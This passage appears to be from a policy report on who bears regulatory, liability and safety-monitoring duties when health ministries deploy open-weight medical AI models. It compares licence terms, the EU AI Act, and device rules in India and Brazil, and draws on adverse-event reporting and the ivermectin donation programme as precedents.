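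The terms still apply to a ministry that uses a contractor. A contractor that passes on the weights or a derivative must provide a copy of the terms and include the use restrictions in its own contract. Offering the model as an online service also counts as distribution.

Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans the unlicensed practice of medicine and "automated decisions" that affect people's wellbeing in areas such as healthcare. The ban on automated decisions appears in a list of types of misleading content, so its scope is unclear. A broad reading would cover a service that classifies a woman's message as routine and answers it without a nurse. 自由時報 describes Jacaranda's MedGemma service in Tanzania as sending advice that nursing staff have approved, which should comply even under the broad reading.

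Google's terms mention device law, which is unusual among open-weight licences. Apache 2.0 doesn't mention it. TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License* reports that developers of other widely used models, including Qwen and Mistral, also release models under Apache 2.0. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 falls between Google's terms and Apache 2.0.

| | Google's health terms (MedGemma 2) | Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4) | Llama 3.1 licence |
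|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's status as manufacturer | User must avoid any use that could create it | No clause | No clause |
| Device authorisation | User must seek it when applicable | No clause | General duty to obey the law |
| Warranty | None | None | None |
| User's indemnity to the developer | Yes, including regulatory proceedings | Only if the user offers others its own support or warranty | Yes, for third-party claims over use or distribution |

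If India's National Health Authority took Gemma 4 under the public licence, it owes Google no indemnity for ordinary use. However, Gemma 4 lacks MedGemma 2's extra medical training. The figures that 自由時報 gives for the small versions suggest that how much this matters depends on the task. On the patient-record tasks in MedAgentBench, MedGemma 2 beats Gemma 4 by less than five percentage points. On a test of clinical calculations, the gap is much wider, 59.1% against 37.9%. A ministry that needs only document extraction could reasonably choose Gemma 4 for its licence.

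### The AI Act and its open-source exceptions

The EU's AI Act adds duties to those in device law. Most of them fall on the "provider", which develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that only uses a system is a "deployer" and has lighter duties. But Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. An integrator that makes a triage tool out of Gemma 4 takes on these duties because it puts the model to a high-risk use.

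Many of these duties don't apply yet. Amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Systems listed in the Act's Annex III must comply from 2 December 2027. That list includes emergency patient triage, so a maternal triage tool might face the earlier date. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

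Open-source status helps an integrator very little. The Act's exemption for AI systems under free and open-source licences ends once someone supplies them or puts them into service as high-risk systems.

Open-source status benefits the developer of a general-purpose model more. The Act normally requires such a developer to give integrators documentation on what the model can and can't do. It waives this duty if the licence is free and open-source and the weights are public, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

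Gemma 4 should qualify for the waiver, but MedGemma 2 probably doesn't, because its licence restricts use. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use 2024* classes the terms as "Proprietary Free", meaning the software costs nothing but its owner sets conditions. So if MedGemma 2 counts as a general-purpose model, a European integrator may have a legal right to documentation for it but not for Gemma 4, which has the more generous licence.

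The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It exempts suppliers of open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this would entitle each European integrator to an agreement with Google about the triage model. That seems hard to apply to weights that anyone can download without contacting Google, and a standard licence with no support clause would hardly give integrators the information and access they need.

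### Liability to the patient

Device law and the AI Act mostly regulate what companies do before and after a sale. The EU's new Product Liability Directive governs compensation. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the technology is so complex that this would be excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect or the causal link.

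The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer, so a developer that device law doesn't cover because it only supplies parts could still owe compensation. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company is liable for the software's defects, rather than the volunteer who wrote it.

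It is an open question whether a large company's free release counts as non-commercial. Google writes that open technology is "good for our company", and its paying cloud customers can run MedGemma 2 on Google's servers. A patient's lawyer would use both facts to argue that the release is commercial. The lawyer could also make the simpler argument that MedGemma 2's licence isn't open-source.

A contract can't exclude or limit this liability towards the injured person, so the words "as is" in a licence wouldn't defeat a patient's claim in the EU. They may still affect how much of the compensation Google and the integrator each pay. Outside the EU, patients often have less legal protection. In a survey of WHO's European Region, which extends well beyond the EU, only 8% of countries had liability standards for AI in health.

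### Rules in India and Brazil

India regulates medical devices under its Drugs and Cosmetics Act of 1940, which since April 2020 has covered software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosis, prevention, monitoring or treatment. The Act defines manufacture to include any process "or part of a process" for making or altering a product in order to sell or distribute it. This is broader than the EU's test, which depends on whose name is on the product. An integrator that fine-tunes weights for a client easily meets the Indian definition, and a foreign developer whose engineers did some of the fine-tuning might too.

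A foreign manufacturer needs an import licence, which it obtains through an agent in India. This rule suits physical devices such as pumps, but it is unclear who the importer is when an Indian agency downloads a file.

India has also begun to build rules and tools for health AI. News On AIR's *Health Minister Unveils National AI-in-Healthcare Strategy and Data Platform* (2026) describes SAHI, a guidance framework, and BODH, a platform that tests models on Indian health data without sharing the data. BODH could help an integrator find faults like the one in the triage assistant. Neither initiative licenses devices or determines who their manufacturer is.

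Brazil's rules are closer to the EU's. Its regulator, Anvisa, defines the legal manufacturer as the public or private body that is responsible for a product's design, production and labelling and intends to make it available under its own name, even if others do the work. A ministry can therefore be a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is abroad, a company in Brazil has to hold the registration, which gives Anvisa a company it can pursue in Brazilian courts. The developer of a component needs no registration, so this requirement doesn't cover them.

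Brazil also lets a health service use unregistered software that it developed solely for itself, if the software is in the lower two of four risk classes. An appointment scheduler with some clinical functions might qualify, but a tool whose advice could lead to a woman with eclampsia being sent home may well be in a higher class.

### Three ways to build the triage assistant

If the ministry's own engineers download the weights, fine-tune them and install the result in all 400 clinics, the ministry is the natural candidate for manufacturer, because it designed the tool and the tool carries its name.

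EU law has an exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. The institution must still meet the basic safety requirements and have a quality management system. It must also show that no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, review experience with the device in use, and correct faults. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale.

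A ministry that owned all 400 clinics might qualify for the exemption, though a regulator could object to the scale. If districts or charities ran the clinics as separate legal entities, the ministry would be transferring the device and would lose the exemption.

An exempt institution has to learn from its own failures, but the EU regulation doesn't require it to report serious incidents to the regulator, as an ordinary manufacturer must. Unless national law adds such a duty, the ministry could find and fix the triage fault without telling anyone outside.

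A ministry that counts as a full manufacturer may have to regulate itself. In India, the device regulator is part of the health ministry, so its officials would have to police a product for which their own minister is answerable.

If the ministry hires a contractor that sells the assistant as its own product, the contractor is the manufacturer. If the ministry commissions the tool and issues it under its own name, EU and Brazilian law point to the ministry as the manufacturer, even if the contractor wrote the code. A contract can require the contractor to investigate faults, but it doesn't alone change who the legal manufacturer is. The parties need to agree early on whose name the tool will carry, because a small contractor may not be able to afford to be the manufacturer. For a device in a higher risk class, an EU manufacturer needs approval from an independent assessor called a notified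 body. In July 2023, only seven of the 35 notified bodies that one group tracked offered an audit within a year, according to González and colleagues.

Later changes to the model can shift the manufacturer's role again. If the contractor is the manufacturer and the ministry's engineers then fine-tune the model for another language, the ministry has altered the device and may have taken over the contractor's obligations. This could happen without the ministry noticing, because its engineers would see the change as adding another small file.

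The manufacturer is hardest to identify when the developer's own staff help with the adaptation, as happened in Google.org's fellowship with Jacaranda. Under the EU's definition, advice on fine-tuning wouldn't make the developer the manufacturer, because the product still carries someone else's name. That could change if the developer's logo appeared on the screen and its engineers wrote the claim that the tool detects danger signs. In India, the help alone might be enough, because it is part of the process of making the device.

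The more Google's staff helped a ministry, the more likely a regulator would be to regard Google as a manufacturer, yet Google's terms forbid the ministry, not Google, to let that happen. A court might refuse to enforce the ban against a ministry that had relied on Google's engineers. But the risk of being regarded as a manufacturer would more likely lead a cautious company to keep its engineers away, even though they are best able to trace the fault.

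### Whether a licence can settle the question

A licence binds only the people who accept it, so a regulator can still apply the legal definition of a manufacturer to the facts. Google's licence reflects this by banning uses that could lead a regulator to call Google a manufacturer. The ban would be pointless if the licence itself could rule that out.

A developer's statements about its product still matter, because they largely determine the product's intended purpose. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between two companies, Brain Products and BioSemi. BioSemi sold equipment that recorded electrical signals from the human brain, and the equipment lacked the safety mark that medical devices need. Brain Products argued that such equipment was a medical device by its nature, while BioSemi said it did not intend the equipment for medical use. The court held that a product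 for investigating how the body works is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose.

That ruling favours developers of general models. A developer that releases Gemma 4 or Llama for any use can say the model has no medical purpose, and a regulator would need evidence that it does. The ruling is less helpful to a company that trains a model on X-rays and patient records and offers it for clinical tools. Google's better argument for MedGemma is that an integrator has to finish the product, and Google's advice to validate and adapt the model supports this. A ministry that installed MedGemma 2 unchanged in its clinics would test that argument, because no integrator would have finished the product.

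Under the AI Act, a company that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its AI system into a high-risk one doesn't have to hand over documentation to someone who does so anyway. Google could hardly rely on this exemption for MedGemma, because it publishes the model for use in health tools.

The licence allows Google to end the agreement as soon as it reasonably determines that a regulator may regard it as the manufacturer, even if the user has done nothing wrong. The user must then stop using the model. A regulator that named Google as the manufacturer to get the triage fault fixed could therefore leave 400 clinics without the assistant.

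## How medicines and medical devices are monitored after approval

Whoever counts as the triage assistant's manufacturer must collect reports of harm and send the serious ones to a regulator. Drug companies and device makers have done this for decades under separate rules. The work is called pharmacovigilance for medicines and post-market surveillance for devices. The two are used to answer different questions, though people often treat them as the same.

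A given antibiotic contains the same molecule in Kampala as in Berlin. When a patient falls ill after taking it, investigators mainly need to know whether the molecule was the cause. The answer matters to everyone who takes the drug, so it is worth pooling reports from all over the world. A device can fail because of a design flaw, a flat battery, a software update or a nurse's mistake. Its manufacturer therefore examines the particular item and, unlike a drug company, can often repair the fault.

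The triage assistant is legally a device, but its errors resemble drug side effects in that a single case proves little. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that doesn't show a malfunction, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is plainly miscalibrated, but no report about a single patient would reveal this.

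### From the clinic to the regulator

Suppose a patient in Spain develops liver failure after taking a new antibiotic. Her doctor can report it to the national medicines authority or to the company that sells the drug, and either must then send the report to EudraVigilance, the EU's database. In the United States, the doctor isn't required to report the case but can do so to the company or to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates both medicines and devices.

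Reports from both routes go to VigiBase, the global database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains with the World Health Organization (WHO). It grew by 3.2 million reports in 2025, to 44.7 million, according to the annual report of WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026). The programme behind it has 182 member countries. An analyst in Uppsala can therefore notice that the same antibiotic has damaged livers in Spain, Peru and Kenya, even if each country has only one or two cases.

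Reports about devices take a different route. If an infusion pump gives an American patient too much of a drug and she dies, the hospital has to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations section *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply*, the hospital only has to tell the manufacturer if she survives with a serious injury, unless it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer then reports to the FDA, and must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

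In the EU, the manufacturer reports a device incident to the authority of the country where it happened, and national law determines whether the hospital must report it too. Regulators exchange some alerts about devices, but there is no equivalent of VigiBase, so regulators in one country may not learn of a pump's failures in another.

| Who reports | EU deadline | US deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Drug company | 15 days for a serious reaction, 90 days for others | 15 calendar days for a serious reaction that the drug's labelling doesn't mention; periodic reports for others |
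| Device manufacturer | 2 days for a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 15 for other serious incidents | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if the public needs urgent protection |
| Hospital, about a device | Depends on national law | 10 work days for a death or serious injury |

The EU may relax its deadlines for reporting device incidents. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simpler rules, partly because the current ones had caused unnecessary costs and delays, as Amand-Eeckhout (2026) explains for the European Parliament's research service. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the proposal would extend the 15-day deadline to 30 days for less critical incidents.

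All these deadlines run from the day the company or hospital learns of the event. American manufacturers have to act on information "from any source", according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. But a developer whose weights run offline in 400 foreign clinics receives no such information, so even if a regulator decided that the developer was the manufacturer, the reporting period would not begin until someone told it about a failure. If the ministry is the manufacturer, the period could begin the same day, when a midwife messages head office.

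Small clinics can fall outside the reporting rules. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, American hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient treatment centres must report, but physicians' offices need not. A country that borrows the American rules would have to decide whether a village clinic with one midwife must report.

### How analysts find a signal

Most reports record only that a patient took a drug and then fell ill, which might have happened without the drug. Analysts therefore look for products and events that are reported together more often than expected. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares an event's share of the reports on one product with its share of the reports on all other products. The following counts for the antibiotic are invented.

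| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The antibiotic | a = 20 | b = 480 | 500 |
| All other medicines | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (20 / 500) ÷ (1,000 / 100,000) = 0.04 ÷ 0.01 = 4

Liver failure makes up 4% of the reports on the antibiotic and 1% of the reports on everything else. Under a common rule of thumb, this counts as a signal if there are at least three reports, the ratio of the two percentages is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4, which means that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than one time in twenty. The antibiotic meets all three criteria, with 20 reports of liver failure and a ratio of 4. Someone then reads those reports to see whether the patients had hepatitis, drank heavily or took other drugs that harm the liver.

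The PRR can be calculated without knowing how many people took the antibiotic. Under-reporting doesn't change it either, provided that doctors under-report everything to the same degree. If they sent in half as many reports of every kind, all four counts would halve and the ratio would still be 4. But uneven reporting does distort it. For example, a newspaper story about the antibiotic and liver failure could double the first count without changing the others.

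The calculation works only if all 20 reports use the same name for the product. If doctors had used ten different names, with two reports under each, no name would reach the minimum of three. The events must also be coded in standard terms. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary, MedDRA, so that "liver failure" and "hepatic failure" are counted together. The calculation also needs a comparison group, because nobody can tell whether 20 reports of liver failure is unusual without knowing how common such reports are for other medicines.

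### What a language model's errors lack

A report on a medicine usually gives a brand or an active ingredient, and sometimes a batch number. But a midwife reporting a wrong rating from a triage assistant may know it only as the app on the phone, and the version could have changed last month without her knowing. If analysts pool reports from all versions, a fault in only one version is harder to detect, but if they separate a dozen versions, they may have only one report for each.

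The event is also hard to code. Device regulators share a set of problem codes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, with 27 top-level categories (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). A rating that is too low could go under output, under computer software or, if someone thinks the midwife typed the symptoms badly, under usage. Three reports of the same fault could therefore end up in three categories.

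There is also no comparison group, because few health services run several triage models and collect reports on all of them. But the ministry could compare reports about the assistant in one language with reports about it in others. Suppose staff send in 200 reports in a year, about problems ranging from frozen screens to wrong ratings.

| | Rating too low | Other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
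| Affected language | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Other languages | 8 | 152 | 160 |

The PRR is (12 / 40) ÷ (8 / 160), or 6, which is a clear signal. The ministry can detect this signal only if the reporting form has a field for the language and someone codes "rating too low" as a separate event. Detection also comes late. If staff report 5% of these faults, the assistant has understated about 240 danger signs by the time the ministry has 12 reports.

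Codes and comparison groups don't help with an error that nobody notices. A drug reaction usually adds something new, such as a rash, whereas a missed danger sign leaves a woman with the illness she already had. The doctor who later treats her has no particular reason to ask what a phone displayed elsewhere.

Babic and colleagues describe a case in which such an error was discovered. In January 2019, a patient got a negative result from HeartFlow's analysis of a heart scan, later had serious chest pain, and returned for another scan, which showed that the first result was wrong. The company reported an injury and, after investigating, attributed the error to a human analyst rather than the software. If the patient had died at home, there might have been no report.

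They also imagine a triage tool so unhelpful that doctors ignore it. Nobody would report the tool, because uselessness isn't normally a reportable problem. A ministry that looked only at the number of reports might conclude the tool was working well.

### How many drug reactions go unreported

Even medicines, which have names, codes and comparison groups, get far fewer reports than they should. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries that found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. This means doctors reported about 6% of reactions, close to the 5% assumed for the triage assistant. The median is for known or expected drug reactions, so it is only a rough guide to how often midwives would report a wrong rating on a screen.

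Even severe drug reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel off. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, but only about 27 (4%) were reported to the national monitoring programme. By contrast, in a study of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at a single Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of the cases. One centre may not be typical, but the difference suggests that reporting depends a good deal on local habits.

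*Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020), a review of 13 studies, found that about a third of health professionals didn't know how to report adverse reactions. But reporting can improve. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) notes that Ghana went from 13 reports per million people in 2012 to 126 in 2018. The increase doesn't show whether Ghana's medicines became more dangerous, since it could come entirely from better reporting.

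Routing reports through the company also gives it a chance to misrepresent them. *Why are there deadly drugs?* refers to documented cases of drug companies disguising the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. An integrator whose contract is up for renewal would have a similar motive to describe the triage fault as a typing mistake.

### AI devices in the American database

The FDA publishes its device reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), so researchers can check how well reporting works for AI. Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. They used the database's labels to class 857 as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths.

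Two products account for 63% of the reports. bioMérieux's system for identifying microbes had 319 and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor had 275. Four of the 20 product codes in the data, which the FDA uses to classify devices by type, cover 82% of the reports. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are worse than others. The manufacturers may just be more diligent about reporting, and MAUDE doesn't show how often devices are used, so nobody can calculate failure rates from the counts.

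The concentration also makes the PRR less useful. An analyst who compared a new triage tool with all other AI devices in these data would mostly be comparing it with a microbe identifier and a glucose monitor. Reports that the tool rated urgency too low would stand out, but only because neither of those products rates urgency.

Many reports lack basic facts, and more often for AI devices than for devices in general.

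| Missing from the report | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The paper also says that 73% of the AI reports do not record whether the reporter was a health professional, although its own counts come to 65%. Either figure is well above the 43% for devices in general. The missing locations are probably a problem with the whole database more than with AI reports in particular. But they matter more for AI, because a model's performance can depend heavily on where it is used and on which patients.

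The labels are unreliable as well. Both reports labelled as deaths concern the glucose monitor, but nothing in their text indicates a link to the device. Another report counts as a malfunction even though the user blamed the false result on his own expired test strips. A heart monitoring platform would have ranked near the bottom by number of reports because it had only two, but both were about emergency alerts that never reached the staff who should have received them. Nobody was seriously harmed, but a repeat could kill someone.

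Ren and colleagues started instead from the full list of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE for each device, and also searched the safety notices manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries.

| Where the device appeared | Devices |
|---|---|
| MAUDE only | 36 |
| European safety notices only | 25 |
| Both | 16 |
| Neither | 826 |

So 94% of the devices had no report in MAUDE, but that doesn't show they are safe. Of the 43 devices that had been recalled, 22 appeared in neither source, so an analyst who relied on these two sources would have had no warning about roughly half of them. Some of the devices without a report may be new, little used or working well, and because the researchers matched records by product and company name, a misspelling could hide a report.

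Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers file an update every three months if they have significantly changed a model's training data or the conditions in which people use it. They also suggest that manufacturers check whether similar patients get similar results, which would catch some faults that individual reports miss. This assumes the manufacturer knows where its product is used, but the developer of an open model usually doesn't.

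### Regulators in countries that import weights

WHO grades national regulators from 1 to 4. Level 3 means a country has a stable, well-functioning and integrated system for regulating medicines or vaccines. By December 2025, 62 of WHO's 194 member states had reached level 3 or earned a place on its lists of trusted authorities, which replace an older category for the strictest regulators. Kazakhstan reached level 3 in April 2026 (WHO, 2026), and Mozambique reached it in August.

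Mozambique was the tenth African country to reach that level, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). The others are Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania and Zimbabwe. The list doesn't include Uganda, where health workers tested EaseHealth's offline model, or Kenya, where Jacaranda runs its message service for mothers. WHO also grades each of a regulator's functions separately, and only 20 countries have reached level 3 or 4 in pharmacovigilance.

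Reporting is just as uneven. WHO's African Region has roughly 15% of the world's people but sent 82,059, or 2.6%, of the 3.2 million reports VigiBase received in 2025. The Region of the Americas, which has a smaller population, sent 1.7 million.

These grades cover medicines and vaccines. A regulator that handles vaccines well may have nobody who can examine a software fault. WHO's assessment of device regulators is too new to show how many countries have a working system for handling reports about devices. WHO added devices to its grading tool in 2025 and helped eight African countries, including Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, assess themselves. In March 2026, Singapore became the first country to reach the top level for devices (WHO, 2026).

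In July 2026 WHO published an interim list of 12 device regulators (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). Other countries can refer to these regulators' reviews instead of repeating them. This arrangement is less helpful after approval. If a foreign regulator reviewed a triage model in English, a Ugandan official can learn little from the review about how the model handles Luganda, and the foreign regulator won't receive the Ugandan clinics' reports.

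Rich countries aren't fully prepared either. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) covers 50 of the 53 countries in WHO's European Region. Of these, 32 (64%) used AI to help with diagnosis, but only four (8%) had a national strategy for AI in health, and seven more were developing one. Kluge (2026), in *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, adds that only one country in four trains working health professionals to use AI. The survey doesn't measure incident reporting, and a country without an AI strategy can still have a good device regulator. But a nurse who hasn't been trained on a tool is less likely to recognise its mistakes and report them.

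Leal, Kohan and Yap (2025), in *AI Governance in Health*, studied eight countries, including the United States, China, Vietnam and Zambia, and found that monitoring of health AI after launch lags behind official ambitions. Their organisation, HealthAI, plans a global early-warning system for harm from health AI.

A ministry can build on existing reporting tools. VigiBase comes with VigiMobile, an app that lets health workers record drug reactions on a phone while offline and send them later. WHO ran training on it in Uganda in May 2025. With a different form, the same design would suit reporting problems with an offline triage tool. Finding people to read the reports is harder. Even WHO's own regulation department has lost 35 experienced staff.

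### What weak reporting has caught

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm. The history of medicines gives this recommendation some support, even though adverse event reporting misses most drug reactions.

In 1961 two doctors working without a formal reporting system, William McBride in Australia and Widukind Lenz in Germany, linked the sedative thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. In 2022 doctors in The Gambia, which has a very small medicines regulator, noticed that young children were dying of kidney failure. Tests found toxic industrial solvents in cough syrups from an Indian manufacturer, and WHO issued a worldwide alert. The alert came after about 70 children had died, but it led other countries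 to check their own supplies.

Both harms were rare and striking. A doctor who sees three babies with the same unusual deformity doesn't need a PRR to become suspicious, and a reporting rate of 5% can be enough when almost nothing else causes the same injury. Reports are much less effective at revealing harm that looks like ordinary illness. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was on the market for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004. Heart attacks are so common that few doctors would have thought to blame a painkiller, and clinical trials, rather than reports, established that the drug caused them.

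When an ordinary medical device misses a case, the fault can still be visible. In 2025 WHO warned that some malaria tests could show faint lines, which led users to read positive results as negative. A health worker can see that a line is faint, show it to a colleague and repeat the test.

The triage fault is closer to the rofecoxib case, because eclampsia occurs in every large maternity service and one extra case attracts little attention. Voluntary reports would probably catch an assistant that recommended a bizarre treatment or stopped working in half the clinics. To detect missed headaches, the ministry would do better to rely on its danger-sign test cases and on hospital records linked to the ratings.

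## Who monitors safety in donated-medicine programmes

Drug companies have given away medicines for decades, often to countries whose regulators had few means of monitoring the medicines' safety. These programmes are the obvious precedent for a developer that gives weights to a foreign ministry, because in both cases the product is free and its maker is far from the patients.

WHO first issued guidelines on medicine donations in 1996, after many donations had become a burden to recipients. Bosnia received about 17,000 tonnes of unusable medicines during and after its war, and destroying them would have cost about $34 million. Under the guidelines, a donation should meet a need the recipient has stated, and the medicine should be approved in the recipient country. Donors also shouldn't send anything whose quality would be unacceptable in their own country.

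Equal standards would be hard for the triage assistant to meet. If the developer's own country would reject a tool that understated danger signs in English, the ministry shouldn't accept one that understates them in a local language. But the guidelines mostly cover choosing, labelling and delivering medicines. They largely leave monitoring side effects to the recipient's ordinary pharmacovigilance, which may barely exist.

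For equipment, WHO's *Medical device donations* (2024) goes further and makes the donor responsible for the post-market surveillance of a donated device. The recipient collects incident reports and sends them to the donor, who should act if patients are at risk. For devices with software, the two should agree on how updates will work and how long they will continue. WHO also wants the donor's responsibilities to last for the device's whole life.

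If everyone followed this advice, a midwife's report of a wrong rating would go through the ministry to the donor, who would have to act on it. But the advice isn't law, and the donor is whoever gave the ministry the finished assistant, possibly a funder with no engineers. A developer that only published the weights has not given anyone a device, so it isn't a donor.

Medical equipment often fails after delivery because it lacks support. WHO cites a study of more than 100,000 pieces of medical equipment in low- and middle-income countries, in which the share out of order ranged from 0.83% to 47%. The figures cover equipment in general, and hospitals count differently because some keep broken machines and others throw them away. Common causes of failure include untrained staff, missing spare parts, dust and unstable power. Model weights don't wear out, but the phones that run them do. A triage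 assistant also keeps answering when its guideline is outdated, so a ministry would find outdated assistants harder to count than broken incubators.

### Ivermectin and the Loa loa worm

In 1987 the American drug company Merck promised to donate Mectizan, its brand of ivermectin, to treat river blindness, giving "as much as needed, for as long as needed". Blackflies spread the parasitic worm that causes the disease, and regular doses of ivermectin kill the worm's larvae. The donation now also covers lymphatic filariasis, another worm disease, which can cause massive swelling of the legs. According to the Mectizan Donation Program's *2025 Annual Highlights* (2026), the programme approved 349.1 million treatments for 37 countries and territories in 2025.

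In much of Africa, volunteers chosen by their villages hand out ivermectin tablets once or twice a year. With no doctor present, the programme had to build safety reporting into the supply of the drug. Twum-Danso's *Serious adverse events following treatment with ivermectin for onchocerciasis control* describes how this worked up to 2001. When a country first applied for ivermectin, its programme manager received reporting forms and a definition of a serious event, such as a death, a life-threatening illness or a stay in hospital. The manager had to report any such event promptly to the donation programme or to Merck. The yearly treatment report also included a question about serious events, so the country could add any it had missed.

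The Mectizan Donation Program's *Our Vision* now requires countries to send safety reports to their national pharmacovigilance system as well as to the programme, which passes them on to Merck.

From 1989 to 2001, countries reported 207 serious events in about 165 million treatments, or 1 in 800,000. At least 28 of the patients died. Cameroon reported 176 of the events, though it had received less than 5% of the treatments. Its rate was more than 1 event per 47,000 treatments, compared with fewer than 1 per 5 million everywhere else.

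The tablets in Cameroon were the same as elsewhere. The main difference was a second worm, Loa loa, which is common in the forests of central Africa. Ivermectin can cause a coma in someone with more than about 30,000 Loa larvae per millilitre of blood. Researchers did not know exactly why, and Loa loa alone didn't seem to explain why so many cases came from one part of the country. Duke (2003), in *Overview*, counts 65 probable or possible cases of this brain illness, 93% of them after a patient's first dose. Symptoms began an average of 1.7 days after treatment.

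The response to brain illness after ivermectin in Cameroon took years, even though a coma two days after a whole village takes the same tablets is easy to notice. The first case occurred in 1990. The district of Monatélé had 17 probable or possible Loa cases in its 1994–95 treatment round, and the donation programme called in outside experts in October 1995. Another cluster followed in 1999, mostly in the district of Okola. *Programmatic and Communication Issues in Relation to Serious Adverse Events* (Haselow, Akame and colleagues, 2003) reports that this cluster involved 23 comas and three deaths, and that a more intensive effort began only afterwards.

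The Mectizan Expert Committee, an independent body that Merck had set up, and the committee advising the African river blindness programme then changed the treatment rules. In areas with Loa loa where people had taken little or no ivermectin before, or where someone had already fallen into a coma, health workers now had to survey each community before treating it. They were to offer mass treatment only where river blindness was common enough to justify the risk. Health education, surveillance and a route to hospital had to be in place before treatment began. The Mectizan Expert Committee's *Recommendations for the treatment of Onchocerciasis with Mectizan* (2004) later gave formal guidance for these areas.

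Haselow and colleagues describe how families in a village learned the early signs of a reaction and told the volunteer, who sent serious cases to a hospital with at least four trained staff. They also recommend that the volunteer watch each person swallow the tablets and that a nurse collect the leftovers within a day, so that nobody takes the drug later unsupervised.

The new system lowered the proportion of patients who died but was somewhat costly, according to *Impact of repeated ivermectin treatments against onchocerciasis on the transmission of loiasis*. The reactions continued. The Democratic Republic of Congo had reported only five of the 207 early events, but *Analysis of severe adverse effects following community-based ivermectin treatment* reports 945 events there between 2003 and 2017, including 55 deaths. Much of the increase probably reflects the spread of treatment into new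 areas. Duke had warned in 2003 that the Congolese region of Mayumbe could be dangerous, because 80 to 90 people there had suffered the same illness after taking an older drug.

Health workers can now also test individuals with the LoaScope, a phone-based microscope that counts the larvae in a drop of blood, and withhold ivermectin from the people at risk. In Okola in 2015, researchers tested about 16,000 people this way and excluded 340 because of their larvae counts. They treated about 15,500 and recorded no serious reactions. The Mectizan Donation Program (2025) reports that experts met to review the strategy in August 2024, 25 years after the Okola cluster.

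### How money affected the reports

Merck pays for the tablets and most of the donation programme's costs, but governments, aid agencies and charities pay for much of the work in the villages. In Cameroon, referral hospitals treated serious reactions free of charge, but only after confirming that ivermectin was the cause. Some patients stayed at home because they could not afford the bill if their illness turned out to be something else. Duke suggests that many more cases would be reported in health areas with free treatment. Differences in who had to pay for treatment may therefore explain part of the clustering of reported cases in Cameroon.

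The lack of reports from other countries is also hard to interpret. Only seven of the 34 countries with treatment programmes had reported any serious event by the end of 2001. According to Haselow and colleagues, monitoring visits from 1999 to 2001 found that many projects neither recorded nor reported side effects. In Cameroon, by contrast, publicity may have inflated the number of serious events reported. The donation programme classed almost half of the 52 reported there in 2001 as mild reactions.

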